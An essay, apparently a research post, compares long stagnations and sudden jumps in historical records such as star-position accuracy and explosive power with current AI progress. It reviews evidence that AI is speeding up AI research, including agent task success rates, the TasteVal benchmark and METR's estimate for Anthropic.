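The length of a stagnation is a poor guide to how much improvement follows. Measurements of star positions became about 12 times as accurate after 1,400 years of stagnation, while explosives became almost 3,000 times as powerful after 1,100. Jumps measured in years of past progress tend to be biggest after the longest stagnations, but this is mostly because the discontinuity formula divides by the past rate of progress.

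In all of these cases, someone who watched only the record had almost no warning. The people who might have seen a change coming were watching other things, such as a prince's spending, the range of aeroplanes or measurements in nuclear physics.

AI differs from the other cases in two ways. Its practical effects have arrived quickly because companies already had customers and computers when better models appeared, whereas craftsmen in 1687 had little use for Newton's mechanics. AI progress also didn't follow a long stagnation, so the argument from stagnation applies only if the most important ability, perhaps forming new concepts, has barely started to improve.

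### Whether stagnation predicts a breakthrough

A forecaster could wait until a record has hardly moved for a century and then predict a breakthrough within the next hundred years. If none came, the forecaster would repeat the prediction for the following century.

| Record | Period with little progress | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of star positions in Europe | 138 to 1586 | 14 | 1 |
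| Explosive energy per weight | 800 to 1945 | 11 | 1 |
| Tallest structure | About 2550 BC to 1889 | 44 | 1 |

The forecaster is right 3 times out of 69, or about 4% of the time. Even this test favors the forecaster, because all three cases eventually had a breakthrough, and a field that never had one would add only wrong forecasts. Lindy's law would have done better, giving a 50% chance of a breakthrough in the next century after one century of stagnation, but only about 7% after fourteen.

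A long period without progress can have several causes, which would all look the same on a graph. Star positions stopped improving because hardly anyone measured them. Explosives stayed weak because chemical reactions release a limited amount of energy. Alchemists invented many useful techniques during more than a thousand years of trying to turn other metals into gold, but they failed because no chemical process can do it.

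A surge of effort seems to be a better sign of a coming breakthrough than stagnation is, though not a reliable one. Between about 1420 and 1580, at least four rulers paid for large observatories. The ones at Kassel and Hven produced the jump in accuracy, but Ulugh Beg's in Samarkand improved on Ptolemy by only 5 arcminutes. In Istanbul, the astronomer Taqi al-Din built large instruments and a mechanical clock in the 1570s, at almost the same time as Tycho, but Sultan Murad III had the observatory demolished in 1580, before it could produce a comparable catalogue.

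### Stuck fields and bursts that faded

Some fields change their methods and still make no progress on the result people most want. Plate tectonics transformed geologists' understanding of why earthquakes happen when they adopted it in the 1960s, but half a century later they still could not predict the day of a large one. Medicine has changed enormously since Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at 122, but no one has verifiably lived longer.

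Other fields advanced quickly for a while and then slowed or went backwards. In Alexandria in the third century BC, Herophilus and Erasistratus dissected human bodies and traced the nerves to the brain. After them, anatomists almost entirely stopped dissecting human bodies for about 1,500 years. Greek craftsmen working later than Herophilus and Erasistratus built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that calculated the positions of the Sun and Moon. No surviving machine from the thousand years after it has gearing as complex.

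In Song China, Shen Kuo recorded in about 1088 that a compass needle does not point exactly south. A few years later, Su Song's team built a water-driven astronomical clock as tall as a house. Invaders captured the capital in 1127 and took the clock away, and attempts to build another failed. Chinese mathematicians of the thirteenth century could solve high-degree equations, but by the sixteenth century even good mathematicians no longer understood their method.

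The medieval Islamic world is a less clear case. It produced fewer notable scientists from about 1150, according to the counts based on Wikipedia, yet Ulugh Beg's catalogue came almost three centuries later. In the fourteenth century, Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus devised a model of the Moon's motion essentially the same as the one Copernicus later used. Some historians therefore reject the idea of a general decline. None of these places had the long, self-sustaining growth that followed in Europe, although all of them had skilled observers and wealthy patrons, and Song China had printing.

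Leaving out such cases can make stagnation look like a cause of breakthroughs when it is not. Here is an invented example with 500 fields:

| | Breakthrough within a century | No breakthrough | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields that had stagnated | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Fields that had progressed steadily | 60 | 240 | 20% |

Suppose stagnation halves a field's chance of a breakthrough, from 20% to 10%. Of 200 stagnant fields, 20 would have a breakthrough and 180 would stay stuck. If historians wrote about all 20 breakthroughs, because they make good stories, but about only 5 of the stuck fields, a reader would find 25 histories of stagnant fields, 80% of which end in a breakthrough. The reader would not learn that the true rate is 10%, or that the rate for other fields is 20%.

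AI Impacts' observation that famous inventions often follow stagnation has this weakness, since it starts from inventions and looks backwards. No one seems to have counted enough ordinary fields to fill in such a table with real numbers. Sempere's list of 50 technologies comes closest, but it doesn't cover sciences.

### Why European science lasted

Rabinovitch (2024), in *How Men of Letters Invented a Scientific Revolution*, offers an explanation for why European science lasted when other bursts of progress faded. Rabinovitch argues that good ideas cannot be the reason, because other golden ages had them too, and that European science lasted because it became part of the culture of non-scientists.

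The evidence comes from France under Louis XIV (1643–1715). Poets, critics and other professional writers with no scientific expertise told educated readers about the telescope, the moons of Jupiter and the genius of Galileo, and presented them as a heroic break with the past. By 1650, a good part of the French cultural elite was interested. A 1660 guide to fashionable society included 14 portraits of people who followed the new science, one of whom had ovens at home for seeking the philosophers' stone. A literary journal printed mathematical riddles alongside news of the opera. With an audience this broad, the new science no longer depended on a handful of specialists and their patrons.

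Secord traced the label "Scientific Revolution" to the early twentieth century, but Rabinovitch finds that seventeenth-century authors were already describing a sharp break. Some of them were promoting new literary styles and benefited from the idea that their age had surpassed earlier ones, so some of the apparent suddenness may have started as publicity.

The explanation is plausible, especially since Taqi al-Din's observatory depended on one sultan. But a study of one country cannot show that science would have faded without these writers. Song China had printed books and a large educated elite, so a proper test would have to check whether its writers took much less interest in science. Rabinovitch warns that comparisons with other scientific movements may be hasty until historians better understand the place of science in European culture.

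If this account is right, AI research seems unlikely to fade for lack of an audience, because companies, customers and governments already depend on it. That is a reason to expect progress to last, but not to expect it to accelerate. European science also lasted, though its output did not measurably accelerate during the seventeenth century.

### More researchers, and researchers that can be copied

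In the 1580s, two observatories did nearly all of Europe's serious work on star positions. AI has many thousands of researchers, and their number and computing power are growing fast, so the next advance should come sooner than it would in a neglected field. But the AI Impacts survey weakly suggests that a single discovery is less likely to bring a large improvement in a crowded field. If so, heavy investment in AI is more likely to produce fast progress along the existing trend than a sudden jump, except in approaches that few people are working on.

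Astronomical skill also spread slowly, because it depended on people like Paul Wittich travelling and on notebooks like Tycho's changing hands. A trained AI model is a file, so a company with enough chips can immediately run thousands of copies, each starting with everything the original learned in training. A new skill could go from one model to a whole research programme in days. But the copies also share the same blind spots, so they are much less varied than an equal number of scientists.

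### AI that does AI research

AI could differ from earlier breakthroughs because a better model can directly do some of the work of building the next one. Newton's theory of gravity did not make him better at physics. Telescopes, printing and calculus did help people make further discoveries, but a person still had to think of each one.

Companies are already handing parts of this work to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work, with an estimated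 rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they trusted agents with harder work.

Completing assigned tasks is only part of research, because someone also has to decide which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Human experts, 24 in all, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt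 at each problem set the standard. The score was

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

for reaching the same result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which corresponds to matching the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The margin of error was wide, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

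However, the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how long they took, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. The models had learned to reach a good result much sooner. That speed is valuable to a company short of computing power, so the faster trend matters, but it covers less than a year.

The models were also cheaper than experts. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

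### How much faster research has become

The most direct evidence on the whole process comes from a single company. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how METR estimated that Anthropic's pace has about doubled. A team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Depending on how METR analysed the tests, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

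Doubling the overall pace would require speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress. Finding better algorithms in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

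pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so doubling that pace with the same computing power takes four times the labour. The table applies this to METR's range of estimates. It assumes that computing power for training grows 4.1-fold a year, that better algorithms were previously worth a sixfold gain a year, and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall speed-up | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required speed-up in labour |
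|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.4 times | 19 times |

Cotra's own rough estimate is a tenfold increase in effective labour, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But the table shows that the labour estimate depends heavily on METR's central figure. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4 times, AI may have only tripled the researchers' effective labour.

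A survey at OpenAI suggests a smaller effect. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A tenfold speed-up would make it worth giving up 90% of the staff. The question was hypothetical, people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, and Anthropic may be further ahead. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 12 is a good reason not to rely heavily on researchers' reports of their own productivity.

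### What could slow the feedback loop

Computing power is the most obvious limit. In Cotra's simple model, a hundredfold increase in labour with the same computing power for experiments would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. The real gain might be smaller, since some experiments take weeks of training no matter how many researchers are waiting. The OpenAI survey fits such a limit, since researchers were willing to give up a smaller share of their computing power than of their colleagues. But better judgement can partly make up for scarce computing power, which is why the TasteVal result matters. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

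Research also tends to get harder as people solve the easier problems. Suppose each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before. After 20 improvements, the next would take 6.7 times as much work as the first. A company that finds improvements twice as quickly gets to that point in half the time, and AI then has to keep speeding up research to maintain the new pace.

The loop may also become self-sustaining only once very little human involvement remains. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model of AI research. They found that if AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, the recent trend in choosing experiments would be enough to make algorithmic progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions they considered. If a third of research spending still went to people, the trend would be enough only under the more favourable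 assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. This is a reason to expect AI's effect to stay moderate for a while and then grow quickly as the last human tasks disappear.

The models also have weaknesses as researchers. On TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Rothmann was checking his star measurements in this way in 1585.

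### The worry about existing ideas

Another worry is that AI will mostly do more of what scientists already do. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, calls this danger "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep getting better while people become less able to ask new kinds of questions. For example, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century and found they were highest on low ground. He blamed bad air, but the low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI trained on his records could have predicted deaths very well without coming up with the idea of a germ in the water, because no one had recorded anything like that.

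In an experiment that bears directly on the comparison with Kepler and Newton, researchers trained an AI model on ten million simulated solar systems. Like a very good set of astronomical tables, the model predicted orbits accurately, but when the researchers examined it they found a patchwork of regularities and nothing that corresponded to gravity.

Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. The difference is small, and scientists in fields with plenty of data may simply be more likely to use AI.

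Tests of AI's judgement support the same conclusion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches.

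These tests are less suited to detecting a revolutionary idea because two of them score a model by how closely it agrees with human researchers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also concludes that open-ended research is still difficult for the best agents. Its researchers call their findings tentative and acknowledge that they are known for taking one side in the debate on self-improving AI.

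Jaffe and Sherburn looked directly for original ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new the method was. None contained a component absent from the existing literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. About 92% of their submissions used or combined known methods, and the remaining 8% modified one. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little for invention, or perhaps most progress in AI doesn't require it.

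AI solved long-standing mathematical problems in 2026, which is also hard to reconcile with a strict version of the worry. But people had posed those problems, and a correct answer was easy to recognise. AI might therefore greatly speed up progress on known problems for some time before it can replace the concepts people use to state them.

### What a historical analogy can establish

A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. The jump in the accuracy of measured star positions shows that a field stuck for centuries has not necessarily reached its limit, and that a smooth trend can break.

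Cases can also suggest mechanisms to look for in AI. Aeroplanes were fast for years before they had the range to break the Atlantic record. An AI agent that works much faster than a person but fails before the end of long projects could be in a similar position, and forecasters can measure both its speed and how often it finishes. The jump at Kassel and Hven came from new funding for a neglected field. That mechanism hardly fits language models, which receive enormous investment, but it might fit an unfashionable approach of the kind Steven Byrnes expects to succeed. The strength of each analogy depends on the evidence that the same cause is present in AI.

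We cannot predict from these cases when abrupt progress in AI would come, because the stagnations in the comparison table lasted between 0 and 1,400 years and nothing in them indicates where AI would fall in that range.

It also cannot give a probability. Seven of the nine cases in that table include a jump of some size. The true share is about 26% if histories with a jump are ten times as likely as others to end up in such a collection, and about 3% if they are a hundred times as likely. No one knows which figure is closer, and adding more famous examples would not help.

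Forecasters who want dates have to rely on measurements of AI itself. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how quickly AI's experimental judgement is improving into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using one forecaster's assumptions from August 2026, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, but future models will show whether it does.
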